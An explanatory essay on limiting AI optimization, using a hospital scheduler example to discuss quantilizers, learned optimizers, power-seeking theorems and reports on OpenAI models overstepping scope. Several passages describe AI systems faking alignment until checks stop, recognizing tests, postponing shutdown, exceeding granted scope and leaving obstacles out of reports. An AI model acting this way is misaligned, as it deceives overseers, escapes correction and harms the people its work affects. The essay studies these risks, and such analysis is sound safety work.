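The hospital's scheduler is an agent of this kind, because each week's timetable affects the next week's waiting list. Suppose the clerks toss a coin each week to decide whether the backlog of follow-up visits grows or shrinks by one, while the scheduler lets it grow 55% of the time. The scheduler's divergence from the clerks is 0.005 nats a week, which would be hard to detect from a few months of timetables. But after ten years, the backlog will have grown by 52 visits on average. Under the clerks, the chance of at least that much growth was only about 1%.

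A limit on visited states would catch this drift if the hospital counts the backlog as part of the state and has records of how the backlog changed under the clerks. But if a new clinic opens nearby, or a database change makes referrals arrive in monthly batches, the scheduler will enter unfamiliar states whatever it does, and the old records won't show what the clerks would have done there. The hospital could put the clerks back in charge for a while to collect new records, but it would have to notice the change first. It would also have to do this repeatedly, because simple new events occur so often.

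The designs that defer to a mentor cope better, because they hand over control when a situation is new. But they assume that the mentor is safe in any situation it receives. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this assumption needs study, because each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions. For example, a clerk who takes over after ten years of the scheduler's timetables may face a backlog that no clerk has had to clear before.

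## Can the limit be imposed on a goal the system has learned?

Quantilizers and the agents that defer to a mentor both depend on a rule that their designers wrote. If a trained network compares plans by a standard it learned, its developers did not write the part that does the comparing and may not know how to weaken it.

### How training can produce a second optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes two levels of search. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well. The network it finds may then run its own search, comparing possible plans against an objective represented inside it and choosing those that do best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". A plainer name is a learned optimizer.

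A system can be good at its job without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; the person who designed it did the searching. The hospital's scheduler could work the same way, following habits that training has tuned, such as offering each cancelled slot to whoever has waited longest. Or it could search possible timetables every week for the one with the shortest recorded waits. Both versions could produce the same timetables throughout training. Outputs alone therefore don't show whether a system is an optimizer, because that depends on its internal structure.

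The developers choose the score that guides training. They choose neither the objective inside a learned optimizer nor how hard it searches, because training settles on whatever combination worked. A toy model in the same paper shows why training might favour a strong internal search. It measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the options that remain, so picking the best of 1,000 timetables takes about ten bits. Suppose the system will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training supplies P bits in total, and producing a system that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of them. Training then favours the x that maximizes

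(P − f(x))/N + x

The first term is the tuning training can give to each kind of situation, since it has to divide its effort among all N. The second is the search the system does on the spot, all of which goes into its current situation.

Let f(x) be x² and P be 10,000. With ten kinds of situation, the best x is 5, and training supplies nearly 1,000 bits of tuning for each kind. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50, and training supplies only 75 bits for each. If cautious developers halve the training, so that P is 5,000, the tuning with 100 kinds falls from 75 bits to 25, but the best x is still 50. P is a constant in the formula, so it doesn't affect the best x unless too little training remains to cover the search, which here means less than 2,500 bits. Gentler training would therefore make this scheduler perform worse without weakening its own search.

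Real training may not behave like this. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions. They also note that training usually improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partial one doesn't help the network perform better. In 2019 they did not think that existing systems contained dangerous learned optimizers, and they warned that checking would be hard because "optimizer" has no precise general definition and researchers can't easily interpret a network's workings.

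"Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggests ways to make learned optimizers less likely. Developers could train systems on a narrow range of tasks, or penalize computing time, which favours habits worked out in advance. But a general-purpose assistant is designed to handle many kinds of task.

### Three places for a limit

Developers could therefore limit optimization during training, when they select among a trained system's outputs, or inside the system.

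| Where the limit acts | Example | What it bounds | What it leaves open | What developers must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard training selects | KL penalty, early stopping | Average departure from a reference model in training situations | The system's own search, and its behaviour in new situations | The reference model behaves acceptably, and training has not produced a strong search |
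| Which outputs they select at deployment | Quantilizing, best-of-n | How much likelier any output becomes than it was without selection | Harm that the system's outputs already contain | Those outputs do little expected harm in the situations where the system will work |
| How hard the system itself searches | Training it to stop at "good enough" | How extreme a plan it looks for, whatever its goal | Harm from ordinary plans | The search stays mild in situations that nobody tested |

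A limit on training works well if most of the optimization happens there. In the toy model with ten kinds of situation, training supplies over 99% of the bits behind each decision, so limiting it limits nearly all of the optimization. The limit is much weaker when the system does its own searching. Suppose the hospital penalizes timetables that differ from the clerks' during training. A scheduler could respond by searching very hard for the timetable that earns the most marks after the penalty is subtracted. In training, that timetable looks like a clerk's, so the penalty is small. After training, the penalty no longer applies, but the scheduler still searches just as hard.

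The advantage of selecting outputs at deployment is that a simple program can do it, and anyone can inspect that program. The weakness is the distribution the program selects from.

A limit on the system's own search is the only one of the three that would do what the argument for limits requires, because it would still apply to the learned goal in unfamiliar situations. It is also the hardest to confirm. Developers can cap computing time from outside, but that only limits how many plans the system examines, and those plans can still be extreme. A scheduler that has already learned to hold back referrals needs hardly any computing time to do so.

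### Sampling from a system that already has the goal

One way to quantilize a trained system is to sample 1,000 of its own outputs and pick at random from the best ten. Taylor's theorem still applies, since its proof works for any base distribution. But its guarantee is relative to that distribution, which the learned goal may have shaped.

Three of the clerks' 1,000 timetables held back referrals, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that sampled from them would choose such a timetable at most 30% of the time. Suppose the trained scheduler has learned to pursue short recorded waits and holds back referrals in 600 of every 1,000 timetables it proposes. The bound is then 0.6/0.01 = 60, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. If the quantilizer ranks these timetables by recorded waits, the best ten will probably all hold back referrals. Raising q doesn't solve the problem, because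 even at q = 1, where there is no selection, 60% of the timetables hold back referrals. In general, the bound is informative only when the harmful share of the base distribution is smaller than q.

Training made the bad timetables 200 times as likely as they were under the clerks, and quantilizing at q = 0.01 can multiply an option's probability by up to another 100. The bad timetables can therefore become up to 20,000 times as likely as they were under the clerks, rather than 100 times. Similarly, a system that has done 50 bits of optimization before it proposes anything has already picked the best of about a quadrillion plans. Quantilizing its proposals adds at most 6.6 bits and removes none of the original 50.

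Drawing more samples may add little variety. If holding back referrals is the best way to shorten recorded waits, the scheduler may propose it 1,000 times, with the clinics in a different order each time. Everitt and colleagues' robot similarly had many routes into the shower.

A better score would help. If the program ranked timetables by waits that staff had checked by phone, it could pick from the 400 harmless ones. The protection would then come from the score's ability to detect the harm, and a hospital with such a score would need a quantilizer less.

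It is safer to keep the two jobs apart. The clerks, or a trusted imitation of them, supply the timetables, the trained system gives each one a number, and an ordinary program makes the random draw. The ceiling then holds regardless of what the numbers mean. Some game-playing systems are already divided roughly this way. Hubinger and colleagues describe chess and Go programs in which people wrote the search through possible moves and a network learned only the heuristics that guide it. They suggest that writing the search by hand may also reduce the need for the learned part to search.

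This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, it usually doesn't fit agents built on language models, because the same network generates plans, evaluates them and determines when to stop. Second, the imitator that supplies the timetables is also a trained network. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that predicting people may require something like human judgement inside the network, including motives for preferring one decision to another. Such an imitator could also be a learned optimizer, and the contamination would then begin earlier, when the timetables are generated.

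### Training a system to be mild

If developers can't write the limit into the system, they might train it in. The hospital could give full marks for any average wait under 45 days, with no extra marks for a shorter one, and deduct marks whenever the scheduler does something drastic without asking, such as closing a waiting list. After enough training, the scheduler stops at 44 days and asks before it does anything unusual, but it may still be unclear what goal it has learned.

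The training record does not determine whether the scheduler is mild everywhere, just as it does not determine which goal the scheduler has learned. The scheduler may always be mild, or it may be mild only where training measured mildness and do whatever gives the shortest recorded waits elsewhere. Both possibilities fit the record equally well. A test in a new clinic could not rule out that the scheduler is mild only in that clinic and the old ones.

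The hospital needs the scheduler's mildness as protection in situations where it couldn't test the goal, but the mildness is untested in those situations too. For example, nobody has tested either one in the first week in which referrals arrive as a monthly batch.

A scheduler that has learned the capped score exactly gets no extra reward for a five-day wait, but it still gains by making a wait under 45 days more certain. If it expects to stay under 45 days with 99% probability, it can raise that to 99.9% by holding back a few referrals.

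### Might mildness be easier to learn than values?

One reply is that mildness should be easier to learn than values. A full description of what patients, staff and the public want from a hospital would be enormous, while "do enough and then stop" is short. Training tends to produce simple solutions, so it might produce the right kind of mildness first. Suppose the exception in "mild except where nobody measures it" takes ten bits to describe, and the bias toward simplicity halves the odds for every extra bit. The odds then start at about 1,000 to 1 in favor of "always mild". Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator had to keep some weight on every such exception, and a reward-seeking system could exploit that weight. A trained network is a single policy, so simplicity counts for more in its case.

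Mildness also doesn't need to be exact. A scheduler that stops at 40 days when it should stop at 45 does no great harm, whereas a small omission in a goal can do serious harm when a system pursues the goal hard. Mildness is also easier to test, because developers don't need to know what goal the system has learned. They can give it hundreds of made-up tasks, each with a known stopping point, and see whether it stops.

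These are good reasons to try, but "always mild" was compared with a weak alternative. "Do whatever earns marks" also predicts mild behaviour wherever marks depend on it, and it needs no exception clause, so "always mild" is not clearly simpler.

Training also rewards persistence, which is the opposite of mildness. A scheduler that stops when the first clinic is full is useless, so the hospital rewards it for trying the second clinic, then the evening sessions, then the hospital across town. The scheduler also has to learn where to stop, and the amount of activity is a poor guide. Phoning 200 patients in a day is probably welcome, while changing one field in another department's database may be quite wrong. To tell these apart, the scheduler has to learn what people have permitted and what they would mind, which brings back part of the values that mildness was meant to replace.

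So the reply is strongest for numerical limits, such as stopping at 45 days, and weakest for limits such as "don't overstep". The number of tests passed also matters. If a system passes 300 tests without overstepping, developers can be 95% confident that it oversteps in no more than about 1% of similar tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day, that could still mean up to about 100 oversteps a day, and the estimate doesn't apply to tasks unlike the tests.

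### Language models that lose track of a limit

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep to numerical limits over many steps. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which were well behind the frontier by 2026. Each model played simple 100-step text games, ten times per game, and could see its full history of actions and rewards.

In one game, two models each had to keep a level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. A model earned a point for each unit it consumed, which raised the level, but if the level was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the gap. Both models mostly managed this. The researchers then gave them two independent levels at once. Playing well meant playing the first game twice, but both models tended to push one level far past its target.

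In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for about 40 steps and then began to overfeed the second, which ended 227 units above its target of 100. In another, it increased its consumption by five units at nearly every step, reaching 325 units in a single step, and finished almost 11,000 units over target. The 325-unit step earned 325 points for consumption and incurred more than 100,000 in penalties.

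In another game, the models had to divide ten units per step between two stocks, with diminishing returns from each and a penalty for imbalance between them. Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing the units evenly, but by the eleventh step it was giving everything to the first stock. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. On the last step, it gained about one point and incurred an imbalance penalty of 460. A hint about the need for balance improved performance, but some runs still failed in the same way.

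Steps of 310, 315, 320 and 325 look more like a model continuing a number sequence than a near-miss goal under strong optimization. The models could see their rewards, and a system that was seeking reward would have stopped. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours a similar explanation, in which the models increasingly copy their own recent actions instead of following their instructions, though it leaves open why this happens only with several objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose make no firm claim about the mechanism. In an accompanying post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also leave open whether the fault lies in the goals the models learned or in the rewards that trained them.

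The results show that a limited test of mildness can miss failures. A developer who tested only one level would have passed both models, and one who stopped after 40 steps would have passed the run that ended 227 units over. According to the post, models usually don't recover once they have flipped. It is unclear how often they flip, because the researchers looked for patterns in individual runs and didn't publish overall failure rates. Some runs succeeded to the end. The games also don't show that larger or newer models would fail.

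### GPT-6.1 Astra

Evidence about newer models comes mainly from OpenAI. During a security test in the summer of 2026, its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the scope it was given. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

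The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the reverse order in a simulation, where GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorized actions against outside targets, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two results don't contradict each other, since the tasks and conditions differed. A model that is milder where its developer measured mildness than elsewhere would be expected to produce these results, but they don't prove that GPT-6 Astra is such a model. They also suggest that staying within scope is not a single trait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on whether the model respects warnings, respects automatic review, and leaves alone a planted opportunity to cheat.

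*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October, because the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in an interview that appears in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization, pressing on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes reaching for outside tools and services when that could be unsafe.

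GPT-6.1 Astra had meanwhile become less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and getting it to persist when it "hits friction". The same trade-off arises in the scheduler example, with the second clinic and the hospital across town. Developers who train a model to persist can't assume that it will learn to stop where they would.

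The public accounts don't include the test scores or the cause of the decline. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. So we can't tell from this case whether GPT-6.1 Astra had a near-miss goal or ran a strong search of its own, since a model could also overstep because it misread its instructions. The case does show that a good result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next, even when only weeks separate them. It also supports testing models before release, since OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public had the model.

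OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to its system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading as models improve. A model that recognizes tests has the information it would need to optimize mildly only during them, though it may not be doing so.

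## Which near-miss goals are dangerous even under weak optimization?

Suppose the hospital overcame these difficulties and had a scheduler that searched mildly in every situation, tested or not. Some goals that fit its training record would still do harm, because they can go wrong without any extreme plan. The hospital would therefore have to rule out these goals as well as limit optimization. They fail in four ways.

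| What brings out the difference | A goal the scheduler might have | Result of pursuing it mildly |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances change | Keep recorded waits under 45 days | Recorded waits stay the same while real waits grow |
| Even a modest result costs someone | Keep the list under 500 names | Fewer patients lose their place, but some still do |
| Power helps with the goal | Anything the scheduler can achieve only while it is running | It may still prevent people from switching it off |
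| An opportunity arises | Book by true dates until nobody checks the records | One easy act is enough |

### When circumstances change

The scheduler stops searching once it finds a timetable that keeps recorded waits at 45 days on average. Then a database change makes referrals arrive in one batch at the end of each month, so a referral waits about 15 days on average before it is recorded. Recorded waits stay at 45 days, but patients wait 60, as long as they did before the hospital had a scheduler. Weaker optimization wouldn't have helped, since even the clerks' old timetables would now leave patients waiting longer.

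The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin, also failed this way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes two more cases. One agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop trees as fast as it could in a place full of trees, then deforested new environments.

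Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as training covers more situations. He adds that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. But a model can know what people intended without pursuing it. Broader training is the better reason for optimism, because developers can stage many changes in circumstances in advance. The hospital could hold back a month of referrals and watch what the scheduler does. Designs that hand control to a mentor when something new happens would also help, since they respond to the novelty and not to the goal.

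### When a modest result already costs someone

Suppose the clinic receives 100 referrals and sees 100 patients each week. With an average wait of 45 days, the waiting list has about 640 names. The scheduler has learned to keep it under 500. In training, the clinic had free slots, so the scheduler could shorten the list by getting people seen sooner. Now there are no free slots, and the scheduler can only reach 500 by removing about 140 people who haven't seen a doctor.

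A system built to make the list as short as possible would remove all 640 people. The mild scheduler stops when the list is down to 500, which is much better, but 140 people still go without treatment. Keeping the scheduler close to the clerks' behaviour would protect those 140 people. If the clerks never removed anyone untreated, a quantilizer sampling from their timetables wouldn't either, and the list would stay at 640.

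Goals can conflict in this way even when they look compatible. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, the goals conflict. A hospital that tests its scheduler only when it has doctors to spare will miss such conflicts, so it should also test when doctors are scarce.

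### When power is useful at any strength

For almost any goal, a system can usually achieve more if it stays in operation and has plenty of resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue means like these, a claim known as instrumental convergence. This may seem to be a problem only for systems that maximize, since a system that needs only a "good enough" result has less use for power.

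Suppose the hospital wants to put the clerks back in charge for a month. The scheduler has 20 plans. One lets the clerks take over, and the other 19 postpone the change and book patients in different ways. The scheduler is a satisficer with a threshold so low that all 20 plans pass. It has no preference for postponing, but if it picks an acceptable plan at random, it will postpone the handover 95% of the time. If the threshold were too high for the clerks to meet, it would postpone every time.

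Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli generalize this point in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, using the video game Pac-Man as an illustration. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it, and if it goes right, it can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer survives in four of them. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both meet that threshold, so it survives half the time.

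Averaged over the six cases, both agents survive two-thirds of the time, as would an agent that chose an outcome at random. This is because an agent that chooses only by value picks each outcome equally often across all the ways of assigning the values to outcomes. If shutdown is one of 100 outcomes, such an agent chooses it 1% of the time on average, however strongly or weakly it optimizes.

The general result compares the set of options available after shutdown, A, with the set available if the system stays on, B. B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping outcomes that turn A into different parts of B without changing the options as a whole. Each of these swaps converts any assignment of values that makes the system favour A into a different assignment that makes it favour B. So for every set of values, at least n times as many ways of assigning them to outcomes favour B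 as favour A. Turner and Tadepalli show that this holds for maximizers, minimizers, satisficers, quantilizers and agents that draw k options at random and take the best. It also holds for any other rule that depends only on expected values.

The result depends on B containing copies of what is in A, not just more options. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order. Shutdown leads to one of them for certain, while staying on offers two gambles between the other two, at odds of 70 to 30 and 30 to 70. A maximizer chooses shutdown in four of the six possible orders, because whenever the certain outcome is worth 9 or 10, the better gamble is worth at most 7.

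The result for quantilizers also assumes that the base distribution gives every option the same probability, which human behaviour does not. If clerks refuse to hand over once in 1,000 times, then by the 1/q bound a quantilizer with q = 0.1 refuses at most once in 100, however many ways of refusing there are. The counting argument therefore fails when the base distribution is trusted, at least until developers start discarding useless plans. Suppose that out of 1,000 plans from the base distribution, 990 achieve nothing, nine are useful and safe, and one is useful because it seizes resources. Developers who keep sampling until they get a useful plan raise their chance of getting the dangerous one from 0.1% to 10%.

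Finally, changing the system's goal must be able to change the outcome it brings about. Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability, and it requires skill. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could produce an agent that left it. An algorithm that explores better can find whatever the reward favours in other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect stronger training methods to produce stronger tendencies towards power, though they call it speculation to extend the results to advanced real-world agents. They also list cases where the results are not concerning or don't apply, including systems whose goals match human interests.

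### Does the theorem predict what trained systems will do?

Thorstad thinks not. His most important objection is that the theorem counts every way of reassigning values to outcomes, but an agent acts on the values it has, and its training did not choose them at random. In his example, he meets an old lady at a crossing and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but not one he could easily have become. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more swaps that favour crime without making crime any more likely.

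Thorstad also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this gives developers an easy remedy, or a sensible agent would not care how many states Dreamland has, because they are all much alike. Thorstad leans towards the second answer. But if the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, it is hard to see why an agent should avoid shutdown because it is only a single state.

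Thorstad's remaining objection is about how far systems would go to gain power. Power in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is compatible with wanting to help people or save whales. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he cares about other things too. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that many systems would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to achieve their goals.

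These objections mean that we can't use the theorem directly to forecast what trained systems will do. The comparison between strong and weak optimization still holds. If a system's goals do make power useful, accepting "good enough" outcomes doesn't by itself remove the incentive to seek it. The hospital also needs to count the goals that fit its own training record, which are not the goals the theorem counts. Suppose staff switched the scheduler off every weekend during training and rewarded it only when it let them. Few of the goals that fit this record would favour blocking a weekend shutdown, but some could still favour blocking a permanent one, because nobody has tried that.

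### Aiming at a target instead of a maximum

An aspiration-based design responds to the problem by changing what counts as success. It gives the system a target for the average value of some quantity, and the system has to hit it exactly. A satisficer that needs at least 30 extra appointments would be happy with the plan that yields the most. An aspiration-based scheduler with a target of 30 treats an expected 60 as a miss. It proceeds as follows:

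1. Calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that it can still reach. The target must lie between them.
2. Pick two actions, one that would bring the expected total to the target or below, and one that would bring it to the target or above.
3. Choose between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the target.
4. After seeing the result, set a new target at the same relative position in the range that is now available, and repeat.

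If one plan adds 20 appointments on average and another adds 50, the scheduler picks the second a third of the time, for an average of 30. The fourth step carries the target forward. Suppose the target of 30 covers two weeks, and opening a second clinic adds 25 appointments this week with probability 0.8 and none otherwise. Next week the scheduler can add anything from 0 to 20. The expected total then lies between 20 and 40. The target is in the middle of that range, so next week the scheduler aims for the middle of its own range and adds 10, whatever happened this week. The total is 35 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, an average of 30.

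The average outcome meets the target if the system's model of the world is correct and the target is feasible, but that alone offers little safety. A system tasked with restoring the Earth's average temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to produce the right average. The protection has to come from the choice of actions in the second step. Since many policies hit a target, while very few reach a maximum, developers can choose among those that hit it by other criteria, such as low variation, small side effects or little gain in control.

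This partly answers the counting argument. A scheduler with a criterion against gaining control would favour the one plan of its 20 that lets the clerks take over, rather than pick at random. But the criterion has to measure control well, and counting all the situations a system could bring about is often computationally infeasible. Developers also have to write the decision procedure by hand, so the design can't be applied to a system that has learned its own.

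Critics reply that the central problem is conflict, which can arise without maximization. A system that wanted only a few trillion paperclips might expect people to shut it down, and could best secure its paperclips by preventing this. In the hospital example, a target of exactly 500 names requires the same 140 removals as a target of at most 500. Supporters of the approach agree that it isn't sufficient for safety, and would also have people review tasks or plans beforehand and reject those that conflict with what others want. Such a review could catch a bad assignment but may miss a near-miss goal, because nobody assigned it.

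### When good behaviour lasts only until an opportunity

A system might also behave well because doing so currently serves some other goal. Grace describes the worry that a system will understand its situation and pretend to share its developers' goal so that they will free it. Its real goal could then be almost anything, but that goal would still count as a near miss because it leads to the same behaviour in training as the intended one.

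Suppose the scheduler has learned the goal of keeping recorded waits short, and has also learned that staff compare the records with the referral letters. While staff keep checking, it books by the true dates. After ten years, the hospital stops checking and lets the scheduler correct dates in the database. The scheduler then changes every referral date to a recent one. This makes the recorded waits look excellent, and it takes one act and almost no search.

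A KL limit averaged over ten years would barely constrain a single such act. A limit on each choice works better. If the clerks would do the same once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that sampled from their behaviour would do it at most once in 10,000 times. The hospital loses this protection if it samples from the scheduler's own proposals instead.

Ten years of good timetables can't rule this goal out. The hospital could stage a false opportunity, but the test works only if the scheduler believes the opportunity is real. If the scheduler recognizes 90% of such tests and reveals its goal in the rest, 20 independent tests have an 88% chance of exposing it. If it recognizes 99%, the chance drops to 18%. A goal that simply produces bad results in new circumstances is easier to find, because it produces them in a staged test as well.

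This kind of patience makes sense only if the system cares about the distant future. Grace points out that someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in playing better. A scheduler that cared only about this week's timetable would gain nothing from ten years of pretence. Giving a system only short-term goals could therefore remove some dangers that remain when only its optimization is limited, although the scheduler might still resist being switched off before the week was over. Grace thinks it is unclear whether training on near-term tasks would produce long-term goals.

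### How much does a small error in values lose?

All of this would matter less if the goals that survive training were close enough to the intended one for people to live with the results. The classic argument against relying on this is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*. As *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* recounts, Yudkowsky imagined a powerful AI whose designers had left out one dimension of human value. The future it created might repeat the same things endlessly if they had left out boredom, or have nobody to enjoy it if they had left out consciousness. He concluded that a future not shaped by a reliable inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing of worth.

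Grace replies that these examples show only what happens when a whole component is missing. A face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but that is a mistake children make when drawing from memory, and a network trained on many photographs almost never makes it. She expects a system that learns values from examples to make small errors throughout rather than omit a component, and she can't think of a small error of that kind that would be disastrous.

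In the example of the clinic with 100 hours of doctors' time, giving follow-ups too little weight does far less harm than leaving them out. An even split between first appointments and follow-ups was best, with a value of 11.29. If the scheduler optimizes as hard as it can but gives first appointments 55% of the weight, it divides the hours 55 to 45 and the value is 11.27. Even with 90% of the weight on first appointments, the value is still 9.81. If the scheduler leaves out follow-ups, the value falls without limit. So far, these results support Grace's position.

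But a small error in the shape of a goal can be as bad as an omission. Suppose the scheduler learned to add up hours, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, without accounting for the diminishing returns of extra hours. Its goal leaves nothing out, but it still gives follow-ups no hours.

The comparison with faces also depends on how people use the network. An image generator produces typical faces, and nobody searches billions of images for the one that scores highest as a face. Grace's comparison fits a system that samples from what it has learned, but a system that searches for extremes will find whatever errors the training examples didn't correct. Much of the disagreement here is about optimization strength. If limits on optimization work, Grace's optimism becomes more plausible, and Yudkowsky's examples involve a kind of search that the system doesn't do.

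Thorstad argues that misalignment must be severe to be dangerous. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to place far too little value on people keeping control, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed the loss of control. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against crude misunderstandings, but a system that was only pretending to be aligned would give the same answer.

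### Where the dispute is about power

Another of Grace's arguments, which depends less on optimization strength, is that people's values also differ, even after long reflection. If an AI system's goal falls within the human range, a future under its control should be no worse in expectation than one under some other person's control. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes a less comforting argument that people who agree about what is good in today's world might, with much more power, choose outcomes that others would find catastrophic. It also lists counterarguments, including that human values may turn out to be similar after reflection, and that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, not just AI.

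In both arguments, the danger depends on how much one party controls. If the scheduler that leaves out follow-ups controls only 20 of the clinic's 100 hours, and people divide the other 80 evenly, it optimizes as hard as it can by putting all 20 into first appointments. The split is then 60 to 40 and the value is 11.23, a loss of just 0.06. A milder scheduler that controlled all 100 hours and stopped at 80 to 20 would lose ten times as much. The staff could also recover the smaller loss by moving some of their own hours to follow-ups.

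Dividing control among several systems helps only if they make different mistakes. For example, if ten schedulers each control ten hours and all leave out follow-ups, none of the hundred hours will go to follow-ups.

The distribution of power also affects what a system has reason to attempt. Suppose a system values a world under its own control at 100, a world that people run at 99, and a failed takeover at 0. Attempting a takeover is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99%. If the system values the world that people run at only 10, a chance above 10% is enough. A small difference between the values it assigns to the two worlds therefore gives it less reason to attempt a takeover, as long as taking over is hard. If a takeover is almost certain to succeed, even a one-point difference is enough reason to try, and weak optimization protects people only if it stops the system from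 taking an easy gain.

This is a reason to work on what systems can do as well as on their motivations. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticizes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His own approach to safety relies on controlling both the motivations of AI systems and their options. Grace observes that society already does something similar with people, since even particularly evil people usually behave acceptably because it is in their interest. She expects this to work less well on more capable systems. In the clinic example, limiting options works as long as the scheduler has only 20 hours, but a scheduler that leaves out follow-ups would have a use for the other 80.

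## What do the limits cost, and would developers keep them?

Every limit described so far lowers the score a system can earn. Even if the hospital could cap its scheduler reliably, both the hospital and the company selling the scheduler would compare the capped version with an uncapped one with shorter recorded waits. Whether they kept the cap would depend partly on how much it lowered the score.

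### The price of a smaller q

How much score a quantilizer gives up depends on the spread of scores under the base distribution. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top fraction q of options score on average φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean. Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that only a fraction q of options exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

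| Options sampled | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Added by this step | Bound on hidden cost, compared with the base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 1.76 | 10 times |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.91 | 100 times |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.70 | 1,000 times |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 0.59 | 10,000 times |

The average score rises roughly as √(2 log(1/q)), so each tenfold cut in q improves the score by less than the one before, while the bound on hidden harm grows tenfold. A hospital that stops at the top 1% instead of the top 0.1% gives up about a fifth of the improvement over its clerks but lowers the bound by 90%.

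In the example where recorded savings followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 4.5 days. The top 1% of timetables would save 11.9 recorded days on average, and the top 0.1% would save 15.1. If the clerks' timetables have an average hidden loss of 0.05 days, the worst case reduces the first saving by 5 days and the second by 50. Choosing from the top 1% instead of the top 0.1% therefore gives up about three recorded days, which is small compared with the additional 45 real days that could be lost.

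### When the best options are rare

Research often has options that are vastly better than the rest, which are very rare under a bell curve. Suppose the hospital's laboratory uses a system to propose treatments, and the value of a proposal exceeds x with probability 1/x². The average value is 20 in the top 1% and 63 in the top 0.1%. Stopping at the top 1% instead of the top 0.1% then gives up about 70% of the improvement over an average proposal.

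Quantilizing sacrifices even more when nearly all the value lies in a single discovery. The 1/q ceiling applies to good options as well as bad ones, so if one proposal in a million is a cure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 proposes it at most once in 10,000 draws on average. For an even chance of finding the cure in one draw, q would have to be two in a million, which would raise the bound on hidden harm to 500,000 times that of the base distribution. Drawing more often doesn't avoid this, because if the laboratory carries out 10,000 proposals, each with up to 100 times the base harm, the total can reach a million times that base.

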